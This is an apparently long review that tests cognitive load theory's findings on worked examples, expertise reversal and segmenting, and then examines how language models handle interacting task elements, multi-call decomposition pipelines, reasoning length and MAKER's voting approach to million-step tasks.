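Sweller and Graham Cooper published the classic experiments on worked examples in 1985, before cognitive load theory had its name. They began by comparing school pupils in Years 9 and 11 with university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. Sweller and Cooper concluded that skill at algebra requires many schemas, and that searching for solutions is a slow way to acquire them.

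In the experiments that followed, some students studied solved problems and others solved the same sort of problems themselves. According to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, both groups spent the same amount of time studying, but the students who had studied worked examples later solved similar problems in about half the time, with a fifth as many errors. The advantage did not extend to problems that differed even modestly from the examples. These students seem to have learned to solve one type of equation very well without learning much about equations in general.

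Later research has confirmed the main result, with a smaller effect. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university and found an average effect of g = 0.48. That would put the average student who studied examples at about the 68th percentile of students who did not. Examples helped both when students were first learning a procedure and when they were practising it.

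Two common ways to improve on plain examples turned out worse than leaving them alone. Many teachers ask students to explain each step of an example to themselves, which sounds like an obvious way to make them think. Studies that added such prompts found smaller benefits than studies that did not. Correct examples by themselves also worked better than incorrect examples, or a mixture of the two. Both results fit cognitive load theory, because explaining steps and diagnosing errors give the student more to handle at once, although the theory would have had an explanation ready if the prompts had helped. (It would have called the extra effort productive.)

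Critics have objected that worked examples look good only because the comparison group gets no help. Two experiments in *The worked-example effect* tested this objection with a Cognitive Tutor, software that supports students while they solve problems. One version gave students ordinary tutored problems, and the other added worked examples that faded, so that students had to supply more and more of the solution themselves. In the first experiment, students with examples acquired about as much skill and understanding as the others in less time. The second experiment also found that examples saved time.

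Later work also found the lack of transfer that Sweller and Cooper reported. Plott and colleagues combined 31 studies of adults who learned either with worked examples or with software that locked some of its features until the learner was ready. These methods helped on tasks similar to the training (g = +0.34) but not on more complex ones (g = −0.08).

### When guidance stops helping

Prediction 3 is that examples stop helping, or do harm, once the solver has the procedure. The evidence for this in people is strong. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller trained groups of technical apprentices from beginners into relative experts and compared teaching materials during the training. At first the apprentices learned more from diagrams with explanatory text than from diagrams alone. After enough training, the advantage of the text shrank, and they found the diagrams alone easier to process. In a study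 of relay circuits, apprentices initially learned more from worked examples than from instructions to explore the circuits, but later learned more from exploring. Since the researchers followed the same people over time, differences between strong and weak students cannot explain the change.

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller list similar findings in statistics, journal writing and Shakespeare. Readers who knew little Shakespeare did better with modern English explanations between the lines of the play, while those who knew the plays well did better with the explanations in footnotes, where they could presumably ignore them.

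The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod in 2025, covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 people. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less support (d = −0.428). The second figure means that the average knowledgeable learner given more support would score at about the 33rd percentile of knowledgeable learners given less. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies were in primary schools.

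Plott and colleagues report figures for several other ways of making a task easier for adult trainees. In the table, a positive number means the method helped, and the top row gives the results of Tetzlaff and colleagues.

| Method | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| More support in general | +0.51 | −0.43 |
| Worked examples or locked features | +0.44 | +0.28 |
| Aids that the trainer gradually removes | +0.26 | +1.34 |
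| Guidance instead of free exploration | +1.06 | −0.34 |
| Lesson controlled by the program, not the learner | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Parts before the whole | −0.25 | −0.93 |

In every row but one, the more experienced people gained less or lost more. The exception, aids that the trainer gradually removes, rests on only eight studies and might disappear with more data. Both figures in the row for parts before the whole are well below the overall average of −0.06, presumably because the researchers could classify only some of the studies by experience. Plott and colleagues also treated several results from one study as independent, which makes small bodies of evidence look stronger than they are. Barbieri and colleagues corrected for this.

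The row for worked examples and locked features is closest to Prediction 3. It shows a smaller benefit for experienced trainees, whereas Tetzlaff and colleagues found harm. The theory allows for both results. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller expect the benefit to shrink when two groups differ a little in knowledge and to reverse when they differ a lot, but researchers can only test this prediction if they first measure the difference in knowledge.

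The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task relative to other learners, not professional mastery. An apprentice can count as an expert after a few training sessions. Whether a model "has the procedure" therefore depends less on its general strength than on whether it can already solve this kind of problem, and a very capable model could still be a novice at an unusual one.

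### Presenting material in segments

Segmenting means presenting material in meaningful portions instead of one continuous unit. A student might watch a six-minute animation as eight short clips, pressing a button to start each one. Unlike the isolated-elements method, segmenting keeps the whole explanation, including the relations between elements, and only adds pauses.

Rey and colleagues (2019) combined 88 comparisons from 56 investigations. Segmenting produced small to medium improvements in what people remembered and in how well they applied it to new problems, and it lowered the load that learners reported. It helped whether the program or the learner decided how long the pauses lasted, so control over the pace cannot be the whole explanation. However, learners spent longer on the segmented material even when the program set the pace, so some of the benefit may come from extra time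 to think.

Cognitive load theory predicts that people who know little about a subject should benefit most from segments. Rey and colleagues found the reverse for memory, with learners who had high prior knowledge gaining more than those with little or none. One possible explanation is that people with relevant schemas can use a pause to connect the new portion to what they know, whereas beginners may just wait for the next clip. But that explanation came after the result, and the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well.

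Other studies find the opposite. Wikipedia's *Expertise reversal effect* describes a 2011 experiment by Spanjers and colleagues in which segmented animations helped learners with little prior knowledge but not those with more. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (De Jong, 2009) describes an experiment by Lusk and colleagues that measured working memory directly. Segmenting raised scores for recall and interpretation, and students with low working memory capacity did especially badly without it. We'd expect this if segments help by reducing the load on working memory. Together, the studies suggest that limited working memory makes segments more useful, but that limited knowledge might not.

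The evidence for Prediction 4 is weak. The prediction is that cuts at natural boundaries help, and that the best size for a part grows with competence. The segmenting studies did mostly cut at meaningful points, but they compared the segments with continuous presentation, so the benefit could come from pauses at any point. To test the claim about boundaries, researchers would have to compare cuts at natural boundaries with the same number of cuts elsewhere.

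The claim about size has mixed support. In its favour, the more knowledgeable accounting students learned more from whole problems than from components. Plott and colleagues found that making a task harder in stages worked 36% better when the difficulty rose with each trainee's performance than when it rose on a fixed schedule, which did worse than ordinary training. This supports adjusting the demands to what a person can currently manage. But the finding of Rey and colleagues is evidence against the claim, and none of these studies tested it directly by varying the size of the parts for people at several levels of skill.

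### Does the theory explain the results or only redescribe them?

Nearly all of these experiments measured test scores, although the theory is about cognitive load, which can't be observed directly. De Jong reviewed the 35 most cited articles on cognitive load, along with newer work, and found that many of them didn't measure load. The researchers inferred from a group's low scores that its load had been too high, then used the high load to explain the low scores.

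De Jong gives an experiment by Stull and Mayer as an example. Students who received ready-made diagrams of a text learned more than students who drew their own, and Stull and Mayer concluded that drawing had imposed extraneous load. But drawing a diagram is also a sensible way to learn a text, so the students might have been doing useful work that was too demanding for them. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Germane load, then still a separate kind of load in the theory, made the problem worse, because a high load could be called germane if learners did well and extraneous if they did badly. De Jong concluded that the theory is "hard or even impossible to falsify". Researchers later dropped germane load as a separate kind, which prevents this relabeling but leaves the load unmeasured.

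Attempts to measure cognitive load directly have not gone well. Researchers usually ask people to rate it, often with a single question on a seven- or nine-point scale. Pollock and colleagues asked their learners how easy or difficult it had been to learn and understand the electrical tests, which mixes up two questions. The group that did best averaged about 3 out of 7. In a study by Kablan and Erden, the group that did worst averaged 2.5. The theory says that learning suffers when load exceeds a person's capacity, so researchers need to know which rating means "too much", but no such rating exists. De Jong also cites more than a dozen studies in which groups differed in their test results but reported the same load.

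Defenders of the theory can reply that they don't need to measure load, because they can count elements in advance. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller argue that anyone who knows the material and the learners can estimate the element interactivity before the lesson and predict which kind of teaching will work. They had tried this in geometry in 2015. Their experiment used the generation effect, the finding that people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves. This seems to contradict the worked-example effect, which is that people learn more from reading a solution than from working it out.

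The researchers predicted that the better method would depend on the material. Novices should learn simple geometry formulas better by producing the answers, because the formulas have few interacting elements. They should do better with worked examples on geometry problems that use the formulas, because those problems have many. Both predictions were right. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more knowledgeable learners, producing the answers worked better for both the formulas and the problems, as expected if the problems had become simple for these learners.

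I find it hard to call that circular...

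## Experiments on models: tasks whose parts depend on one another

Language models are easier to test this way than students, because a program can generate thousands of puzzles with as many interacting pieces as the researcher wants. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. Most kept the whole task in one prompt and varied either the number of pieces or the layout. Those experiments test an assumption that Predictions 1 and 2 both depend on, that many interacting pieces make a task hard for a model, as they do for a beginner. They can't settle the predictions themselves, which are about splitting a task up.

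### More load in the same prompt

The puzzles in *CogniLoad* are about people whose clothes and habits keep changing. Brent, for example, begins with green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music. Statements such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music" then change these details in order. At the end, the model has to give one fact about one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks.

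The puzzles can be varied in length (20 to 250 statements), difficulty (1 to 10), and the share of statements that affect the person in the question (5% to 95%). The remaining statements are distractors. The researchers intended difficulty to represent intrinsic load, distractors to represent extraneous load, and length to represent the conditions that demand germane load, which cognitive load theorists no longer count separately.

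Of the three, length mattered most across the 22 models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, solved 89% of puzzles with 20 statements, 48% with 100 and 27% with 250. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to 76%. Only GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, solved more than half of the longest puzzles. Raising the difficulty from 1 to 10 lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 100% to 82% and the Llama model's from 82% to 36%.

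Some of the effect of length came from a token limit. The prompt and answer together could take up no more than about 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles. Most other models finished, and their most common mistake was losing track of the changes.

The difficulty setting is hard to interpret because it changes several things at once. At level 10 there are ten people instead of two, ten attributes per person instead of one, and eleven possible values for each attribute instead of three. A single statement can also have up to ten conditions and make up to ten changes. Any of these could have caused the drop in accuracy. The extra people add no element interactivity, because each statement changes a person according only to that person's own attributes. A solver answering a question about Brent can therefore ignore the other nine people.

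The distractor setting has a similar problem. Cognitive load theory predicts that accuracy should fall as the share of irrelevant statements rises, but most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better when almost none were. This is probably because the total length stayed fixed, so adding distractors also left fewer relevant statements to track. In a puzzle of 100 statements with 5% relevant, only five affect the person in the question.

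Gupta and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark, CogLoadBench, by changing only the presentation of each problem. In their standard maths prompt, the model gets ten word problems and has to answer one. Mixing the statements of all ten together lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%, as mentioned earlier. Shuffling the statements only within each problem lowered it to 76.3%.

Shuffling statements within a problem did a surprising amount of harm. In one published example, Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10. The answer is 241 whatever order the statements come in. In the published examples of shuffled text, the statements also keep labels that show which problem they belong to and their original position in it, so the models had the information needed to restore the order.

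Mixing the pieces of several problems together reduced accuracy more than adding whole problems to the prompt. Accuracy was 75.3% with fifty complete problems in the prompt, compared with 55.1% with ten problems mixed together. Models were also bad at inferring relations that the text left implicit. When Gupta and colleagues took chains of statements in which one substance turns into another and replaced a substance's name with a phrase such as "the latter", accuracy fell from 91.3% to 54.4%.

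These five models had at most 14 billion parameters, but larger models were sensitive to presentation too. In a test on real legal contracts, Gupta and colleagues surrounded the relevant passage with 49 irrelevant ones. The average score of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models fell by 26.9 points, to 47.5 out of 100.

None of this tests the central claim of cognitive load theory, that bad presentation does the most harm when the task is already demanding. To test it, researchers would have to vary presentation and difficulty together. Gupta and colleagues wrote harder versions of their maths and analogy problems, which lowered accuracy by 16.9 and 56.6 points respectively. But they used the harder versions only to check an internal measure of load, and did not shuffle them.

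Comparing models is a rough substitute for varying difficulty, since the same problem should be more demanding for a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest at maths and lost the most when the problems were mixed together, 40.5 points. But Qwen3-14B, the strongest, lost 33.0 points, more than the smaller Qwen3-8B, which lost 25.0. *CogniLoad* varied both distractors and difficulty, and its graphs show that the dip in accuracy at middling levels of distraction gets deeper as difficulty rises, as the theory predicts. However, the paper describes this pattern only from the graphs, and its statistical model has no term for it.

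### Relating many things at once

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests interactivity more directly by applying Halford and colleagues' concept of relational complexity to models. It covers Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, which were among the strongest models at the end of 2025 and have since had several successors.

In the algebra tasks, the model gets a grid of numbers that follows a rule and chooses the missing number from eight options, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time. All three models did well on rules that relate only one or two numbers, with 91% accuracy even on 30 by 30 grids. They did far worse when the last number in each row was the sum of all the others, with some columns counted as negative. To work out which columns are negative, a solver has to consider all of them together. On a 9 by 9 grid, only GPT 5.2 beat guessing, with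 21% accuracy.

The researchers then separated the size of the grid from the complexity of the rule by using three-dimensional grids in which each number is the sum of a fixed number of earlier ones. Accuracy was higher on larger grids, presumably because they contain more examples of the rule, and lower when the rule added five numbers instead of four. With four numbers, accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% on small grids and from 77% to 87% on large ones. With five, it ranged from 41% to 50% on small grids and from 53% to 64% on large ones. With six, the models did no better than chance on grids of any size, but that rule also used remainders after division by 7, so the number of terms was not the only change.

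One result in the benchmark is harder to interpret. In this task, every row contains the same numbers in a different order, and the solver has to find the number missing from an incomplete row. The researchers give the task a relational complexity of 30 when the rows have 30 numbers. But a solver can take a complete row and cross off one number at a time, which is long but simple. Claude and Gemini fell to chance on this task, and failing to keep track of the numbers would explain that as well as relational complexity does.

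The biology task has a different problem, which is that its scoring alone could make accuracy fall as the number of species grows. The model has to name all the species in an evolutionary tree that independently acquired the same stretch of genetic sequence, and an answer counts only if the whole set is right. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25, which the researchers attribute to relational complexity. But a model with an independent 77% chance of being right about each species would get all four right 35% of the time and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time, an even steeper fall than the real one.

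The sums of four and five numbers are therefore the best remaining evidence that interactivity itself makes a task harder for strong models. Raising the limit on the models' output from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 gave them more room to reason, but accuracy on two of the algebra tasks tended to rise by only two or three points.

### Cutting a task where few relations cross

If models struggle to relate many things at once, splitting a task should help, as long as the split doesn't separate things that have to be considered together. Xu and colleagues tested a task whose parts barely depend on one another. The model has to look up the value for a given key in a list of up to 128,000 tokens. If the list is split, the worker whose portion contains the key also has its value, and can answer without knowing about the other portions. Most models became less accurate as the list grew, with accuracy falling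 rapidly beyond some tens of thousands of tokens.

Xu and colleagues found that on long inputs, weaker models working on portions of the text often did better than GPT-4o working on the whole text. The advantage disappeared when the answer depended heavily on combining information from different portions. Prediction 1 would lead us to expect both findings, though the length at which splitting starts to help has probably changed since GPT-4o came out in 2024.

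Zhou and colleagues tested tasks whose parts constrain one another, using logic problems told as stories. The model has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions without breaking any of the story's conditions. In each round, it proposes some answers, and software reports whether they break a condition.

In the ordinary version, the model gets the full list of conditions every time. In the split version, software first finds a tree decomposition with the lowest treewidth it can, to keep the largest group of questions that must stay together as small as possible. When the model breaks a condition, the software shows it only the conditions in the same group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 58.1% of the problems in the split version and 49.3% in the ordinary one, while Llama-3-70B completed 36.5% and 21.5%.

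Splitting problems without regard to their structure did not work as well. On a smaller sample, a generic divide-and-conquer method solved 21.95% of the problems, the same as the unsplit version, but used about five times as many tokens. Splitting by treewidth solved 29.27% and used fewer tokens than either. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 problems, which would mean that splitting by treewidth solved 12 and the other two methods solved 9 each.

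The larger comparison also leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. Llama-3-70B scored 34.8% with Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several candidate answers at once without hiding any conditions. That is almost as high as its score with splitting by treewidth, though Tree of Thoughts used about eleven times as many tokens on the smaller sample. Nobody tried random groups of the same size, so part of the gain may come simply from a shorter list of conditions. Zhou and colleagues also do not report whether splitting helped more on problems with low treewidth, as Prediction 1 implies it should.

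There is another reason for caution. Every round of the split version included the full story, all the answers so far and a reliable warning when something was wrong. The relations between groups never had to fit into a short message from one call to the next. Commercial systems often lack such a shared record, and few real tasks come with software that can point to the broken condition. (As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a standard constraint solver could handle these logic problems outright.)

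They also tried the method on a more practical task, turning English questions into database queries. Each call received the question, the work so far and a few linked tables, and a final call merged the pieces into one query. Accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for Tree of Thoughts, which received the whole database description. Prediction 2 recommends this arrangement, in which a last step handles the relations between the parts. But the split version also left out irrelevant tables, which would help with or without a split.

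### What is lost between calls

Bu and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of what happens when a later call lacks the original problem. They tested 21 open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 200 school word problems with awkward numbers from GSM-Hard.

Bu and colleagues' main pipeline has four calls. The first lists the numerical quantities in the problem and what has to be found. A later call turns these into arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer. In the strict version, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output and is told that it does not have the original problem. The other version shows the original problem again to a later part of the pipeline, which is called re-grounding. Both versions use the same models, instructions and output limits, so the difference in accuracy comes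 from the interfaces between calls. Bu and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the decomposition tax.

The table gives the results on MATH-500 for the model with the largest loss, gemma-3-12B, and for the three newest models in the study.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
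| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

All four models did best when they answered the problem in one call. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy was four-fifths lower in the strict pipeline than in a single call, and re-grounding recovered 63% of the gap. That was also the median recovery across all comparisons in which a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline.

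Of the 20 models that ran the four-call pipeline, 17 had a loss on MATH-500 that was too large to attribute to chance, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. An earlier study of question answering, by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in 2023, found a much smaller loss of 3.8 points when a model answered each sub-question in a separate context.

The strict pipeline is a harsh test because each later call sees only the latest message, without the original problem or anything else that earlier calls wrote. Many real pipelines pass on more. In least-to-most prompting, for example, the model solves a series of sub-questions, and each new call includes all the earlier answers. Bu and colleagues think strict pipelines are common in practice because context limits often leave room for only one message, but they have no data on this.

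#### Why re-grounding helps

A re-grounded call has a longer prompt, and the extra length alone sometimes improves a model's performance. To rule this out, Bu and colleagues tested three models with a placebo on GSM-Hard. The later calls included the original problem with every word, or every word but one, blanked out. This added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by half a point to one point. They did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the losses were largest, and no one gave the strict pipeline the same number of tokens to use for something more useful, such as a second attempt.

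Bu and colleagues also tested the same three models on problems with only some of the words blanked out. They had predicted that showing half the words would recover at least 30% of the lost accuracy, but it recovered almost none on any of the three models. Showing three-quarters of the words recovered between 15% and 40%, and the rest returned only as the problem became complete.

Cognitive load theory could explain this, because it holds that understanding begins only when someone can deal with all the interacting elements together. A more mundane explanation is that nobody can solve a word problem if one of its numbers is missing, however simple the problem is. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the test on problems with few interacting elements, and blank out only words that the solver doesn't need.

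#### What the message contains

Bu and colleagues also changed what the first call passed on. Suppose one train leaves at 9:00 at 60 km/h, another follows at 10:00 at 90 km/h, and the problem is to find when the second catches the first. A call that lists the quantities might pass on "9:00, 10:00, 60 km/h, 90 km/h" and the question. This list doesn't show which speed goes with which train, so the next call could swap them, which would make the second train too slow to catch the first.

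The researchers tested two changes to the three-call pipeline. One was to request "every relationship stated between them", which shrank the loss on all nine models. The other was to have the first call write ordinary prose instead of a list. The table shows how many points gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 in each case, compared with the same pipeline after re-grounding.

| What the first call passes on | As prose | As a list |
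|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, relationships and the question | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Switching from a list to prose helped almost as much as asking for the relationships, probably because it is hard to write a sentence about two trains without connecting each train to its speed. A list of quantities without their relationships was by far the worst option. The format mattered less on GSM-Hard, where it changed the loss by less than five points for three of the four models.

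In all four versions, the model is asked for "the numerical quantities given", which suits a word problem about trains but not a competition problem about a polynomial or a triangle. A model that follows this instruction literally may discard most of what matters. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-call pipeline, the loss from the bare list shrank by between 11.5 and 35.0 points for each of the seven models that had shown a loss. So part of the improvement from 36.5 to 7.0 points may come from fixing an unsuitable instruction, and we shouldn't expect the added phrase to help as much elsewhere.

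The loss itself does not depend on that wording. In a four-call pipeline, four of five models still showed the loss after the mathematical vocabulary was removed, and gemma-3-12B's loss rose from 35.5 points to 45.0.

#### Where to show the problem again

If only one later call can receive the original problem, choosing a call after the point where the damage happens can work better than choosing the earliest one, even though everything afterwards builds on the earliest. Bu and colleagues built a three-call pipeline in which the first call restates the problem fully and the second condenses it to a list for the third. Showing the problem to the third call worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models tested, on both benchmarks.

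For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding both calls recovered 25.0 points of accuracy on MATH-500. Re-grounding only the third call recovered 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the second lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. All seven models did worse on MATH-500 with only the second call re-grounded than with no re-grounding. The second call already had a decent restatement of the problem, and its instructions still told it to condense whatever it received.

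Bu and colleagues had a rule for predicting which call will perform worse. They expected a loss when a call receives a condensed message and must output only an expression, but no loss when it may reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they wrote down their predictions and the results that would count against the rule.

The rule failed. In one of the new pipelines, the call that was free to reason lost more than the restricted call on all four models. On gemma-3-12B, the free call lost 46.0 points and the restricted call lost 9.0. In the other pipeline, the rule predicted no loss anywhere, but three of the four models lost between 6 and 10.5 points. Of the four decisive predictions, three were wrong and one was void. The losses in the first pipeline were largest at the main problem-solving call. That pattern may prove to be a better rule, but Bu and colleagues found it afterwards,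 and they recommend measuring each call separately.

This failure also matters to anyone hoping to apply teaching research to pipelines. Although the refuted rule was not part of cognitive load theory, it was a sensible guess about where missing information would hurt, and the people who made it had already run hundreds of comparisons.

### How Predictions 1 and 2 fare

Prediction 1 is that a cut helps when few relations cross it and hurts when many do. The evidence is good at the two extremes. When Xu and colleagues split a long list for a lookup task, no relations crossed the cuts, and splitting helped. In a strict mathematics pipeline, everything the solver needed had to cross the first cut, and accuracy fell sharply.

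There is very little evidence between these extremes. The two sets of results differ in task, length and model as well as in the number of crossing relations. Bu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of these relations by using the same four-call pipelines on mathematics and on LastLetter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Each letter can be found without knowing the others, so the parts hardly interact. The loss was smaller on LastLetter in all four comparisons. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on LastLetter. But the comparisons involved only two models, and several other models could not do the task or did not produce answers that the scoring software could read.

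Puzzles like those in *CogniLoad* could test this. In the existing puzzles, the people never affect each other, so a pipeline could follow each person in a separate call without losing any information. Researchers could gradually add statements that make one person's clothes depend on another's, while keeping the length and the format of the messages fixed. If Prediction 1 is right, the pipeline should start ahead of the single call and fall behind as the number of these statements grows.

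The theory concerns the number of relations that cross a cut, but the pipeline experiments varied how many of those relations the message preserved, and this alone made a large difference. An engineer who has to split a highly interactive task may therefore gain more from improving the interface than from looking for a better place to cut.

Prediction 2 is that work on isolated parts helps only if a later step handles the whole task, including the relations between its parts. That condition has held up so far. Re-grounding provides such a step, and it helped most when it came after the relations had gone missing. Zhou and colleagues also found their gains with a design in which every call could consult the whole story.

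The isolated work may not be useful. In the four-call pipeline, the re-grounded version scored 12 points lower than a single call on average and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. The true gap may be wider, because some of the single calls reached the output limit before finishing. The later calls had the whole problem and the notes from earlier calls, but still did worse than a model that had only the problem. However, some of those later calls had to output an expression without reasoning, which would hurt their performance however good the notes were.

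Research on students offers a possible reason for this. Isolated elements helped the novices in Pollock's experiments but made no difference to people who already knew something about the field. Gemma-4-12B solves 86.5% of these problems in one call, so it resembles the second group more than the novices. The logic problems fit the same pattern. Llama-3-70B solved only 21.5% of them unaided and gained 15.0 points from splitting, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.3% and gained 8.8 points. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two models and Claude attempted only half the problems.

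It is also unclear how far the losses apply to today's strongest models. Bu and colleagues tested only models that are small by current standards, and nearly all their evidence is from mathematics. The three newest models they tested lost an average of 23.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 33.8 for three older ones, so the problem may be shrinking as models improve. A stronger model might write a better summary without being told to keep the relationships. But its answers from a single call would also be better, and in the table even a re-grounded pipeline has trouble matching a single call.

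A re-grounded call may also solve the problem afresh without using the notes, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of whether working on parts first helps. Researchers could test this by giving the final call the same instructions and the original problem, along with the correct notes, no notes, or notes from a different problem. If the correct notes made no difference, the earlier calls would be unnecessary.

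## Experiments on models: how many steps and how many workers

Prediction 4 is that dividing a task at natural boundaries helps, and that the best size for a part grows with the solver's competence. The best evidence about size comes from single calls. A model that writes out its reasoning already divides the task into steps, so researchers can compare long and short solutions without any losses between calls.

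### How long a chain of thought should be

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave hard competition problems to four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Each model wrote 60 solutions to each of 30 problems, varying the length as much as possible, and the researchers counted the reasoning steps. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was most accurate when it took 14 steps, and the largest (72 billion) when it took 4. Across 100 problems, the harder ones, which the smallest model failed more often, tended to have longer best solutions (r = 0.57).

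The 72-billion-parameter model was up to 40 points less accurate at its longest solution length than at its best one. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best length after seeing the scores, and with 60 solutions per problem some lengths will do well by luck. A model may also write a long solution because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Wu and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner experiment. They trained small models from scratch to add up lists of numbers and controlled how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 68% with 24 steps, 89% with 12, and 96% with five. With even fewer steps, accuracy eventually fell again. The best number of steps was lower for models with more layers and higher for longer sums.

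Their explanation is that two things can go wrong at each step. The model can set out the wrong sub-problem, with probability σ, or it can set out the right one and get the wrong answer. If a sum has T additions and the model takes N steps, each step contains T/N additions. Wu and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong answer is T/(NM), where M is a measure of how many additions the model can handle at once. Leaving out a constant, the accuracy is

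A(N) = [(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

Suppose T is 24, M is 40 and σ is 2%. A model that does everything in one step is right 39% of the time. Using three steps raises this to 48%, but using 24 lowers it to 34%, because the model has 24 chances to set out the wrong sub-problem. The best number of steps is inversely proportional to the model's capacity, M.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best reasoning length for one Qwen model rose steadily from school word problems through five levels of competition mathematics. Within each of three model families, the larger models settled on shorter solutions during training. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a length at which accuracy peaks across a range of logic and tracking tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory to derive why the best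 length falls as models get larger.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) extends the finding to reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. When a model answered the same mathematics question several times, its shortest attempt was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one, and its longest attempt was less accurate than a random one. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because nobody controlled the length, so confusion may have caused both the extra words and the wrong answers.

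#### Is this expertise reversal?

The results look a lot like expertise reversal. A detailed breakdown helps a weak model but hinders a strong one, much as explanatory text helped new apprentices but later hindered them. M also resembles a person's stock of schemas, since both determine how much the solver can treat as a single step.

Extra steps probably harm models and human experts for different reasons, though. An unnecessary explanation burdens experts even if every word is correct, whereas in Wu and colleagues' account an unnecessary step harms a model's performance because the model might get it wrong. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving a strong model the first half of a correct solution, written in either large or tiny steps, and letting it finish. If the tiny steps still lowered accuracy, the cause would be closer to the one in people.

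*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered on questions that the model got right only some of the time. It made little difference on easy questions or on those the model could hardly ever solve. This pattern of harm also differs from expertise reversal, which might lead us to expect long reasoning to do the most damage on easy questions.

Wu and colleagues' results on training match expertise reversal more closely. A six-layer model trained on solutions of the best length for its size beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths. Wu and colleagues warn against giving models of every size the same worked solutions, and teachers draw the same conclusion about students from expertise reversal. Models can also correct the length themselves. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for right answers to sums with 24 additions, it gradually shifted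 towards using five steps, the most accurate length.

### A million steps without a mistake

The longest error-free run by a system of language models used the smallest steps possible, which is surprising if small steps are so bad for accuracy. The system, called MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks and is described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025).

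The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models that wrote out all the moves in a single call usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, for which the shortest solutions are 31 and 63 moves. With more disks, their success rate soon fell to zero.

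MAKER uses a separate call for every move. Each call receives a general strategy for the puzzle, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting arrangement. MAKER samples several independent answers for each step and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards as suspect any answer that is too long or doesn't follow the required format. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and a margin of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly.

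#### What the voting does

Let p be the chance that the model gets one step right, s the number of steps in the whole task, m the number of steps in each call, and k the required margin. Meyerson and colleagues derive

P(success) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]^(−s/m)

Suppose the model gets 99% of moves right, and each call makes one move. Without voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is practically zero. With a margin of three votes, the chance that voting picks a wrong move is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ = (0.01/0.99)³, or about one in a million, which leaves a 34% chance of completing the whole run. Raising the margin to four votes cuts the chance of a wrong pick to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of completing the run to 99%.

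This explains most of the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues' results. In an ordinary chain of thought, every extra step can introduce an error that no later step corrects. Voting removes nearly all of these errors as they happen, so small steps lose their main drawback.

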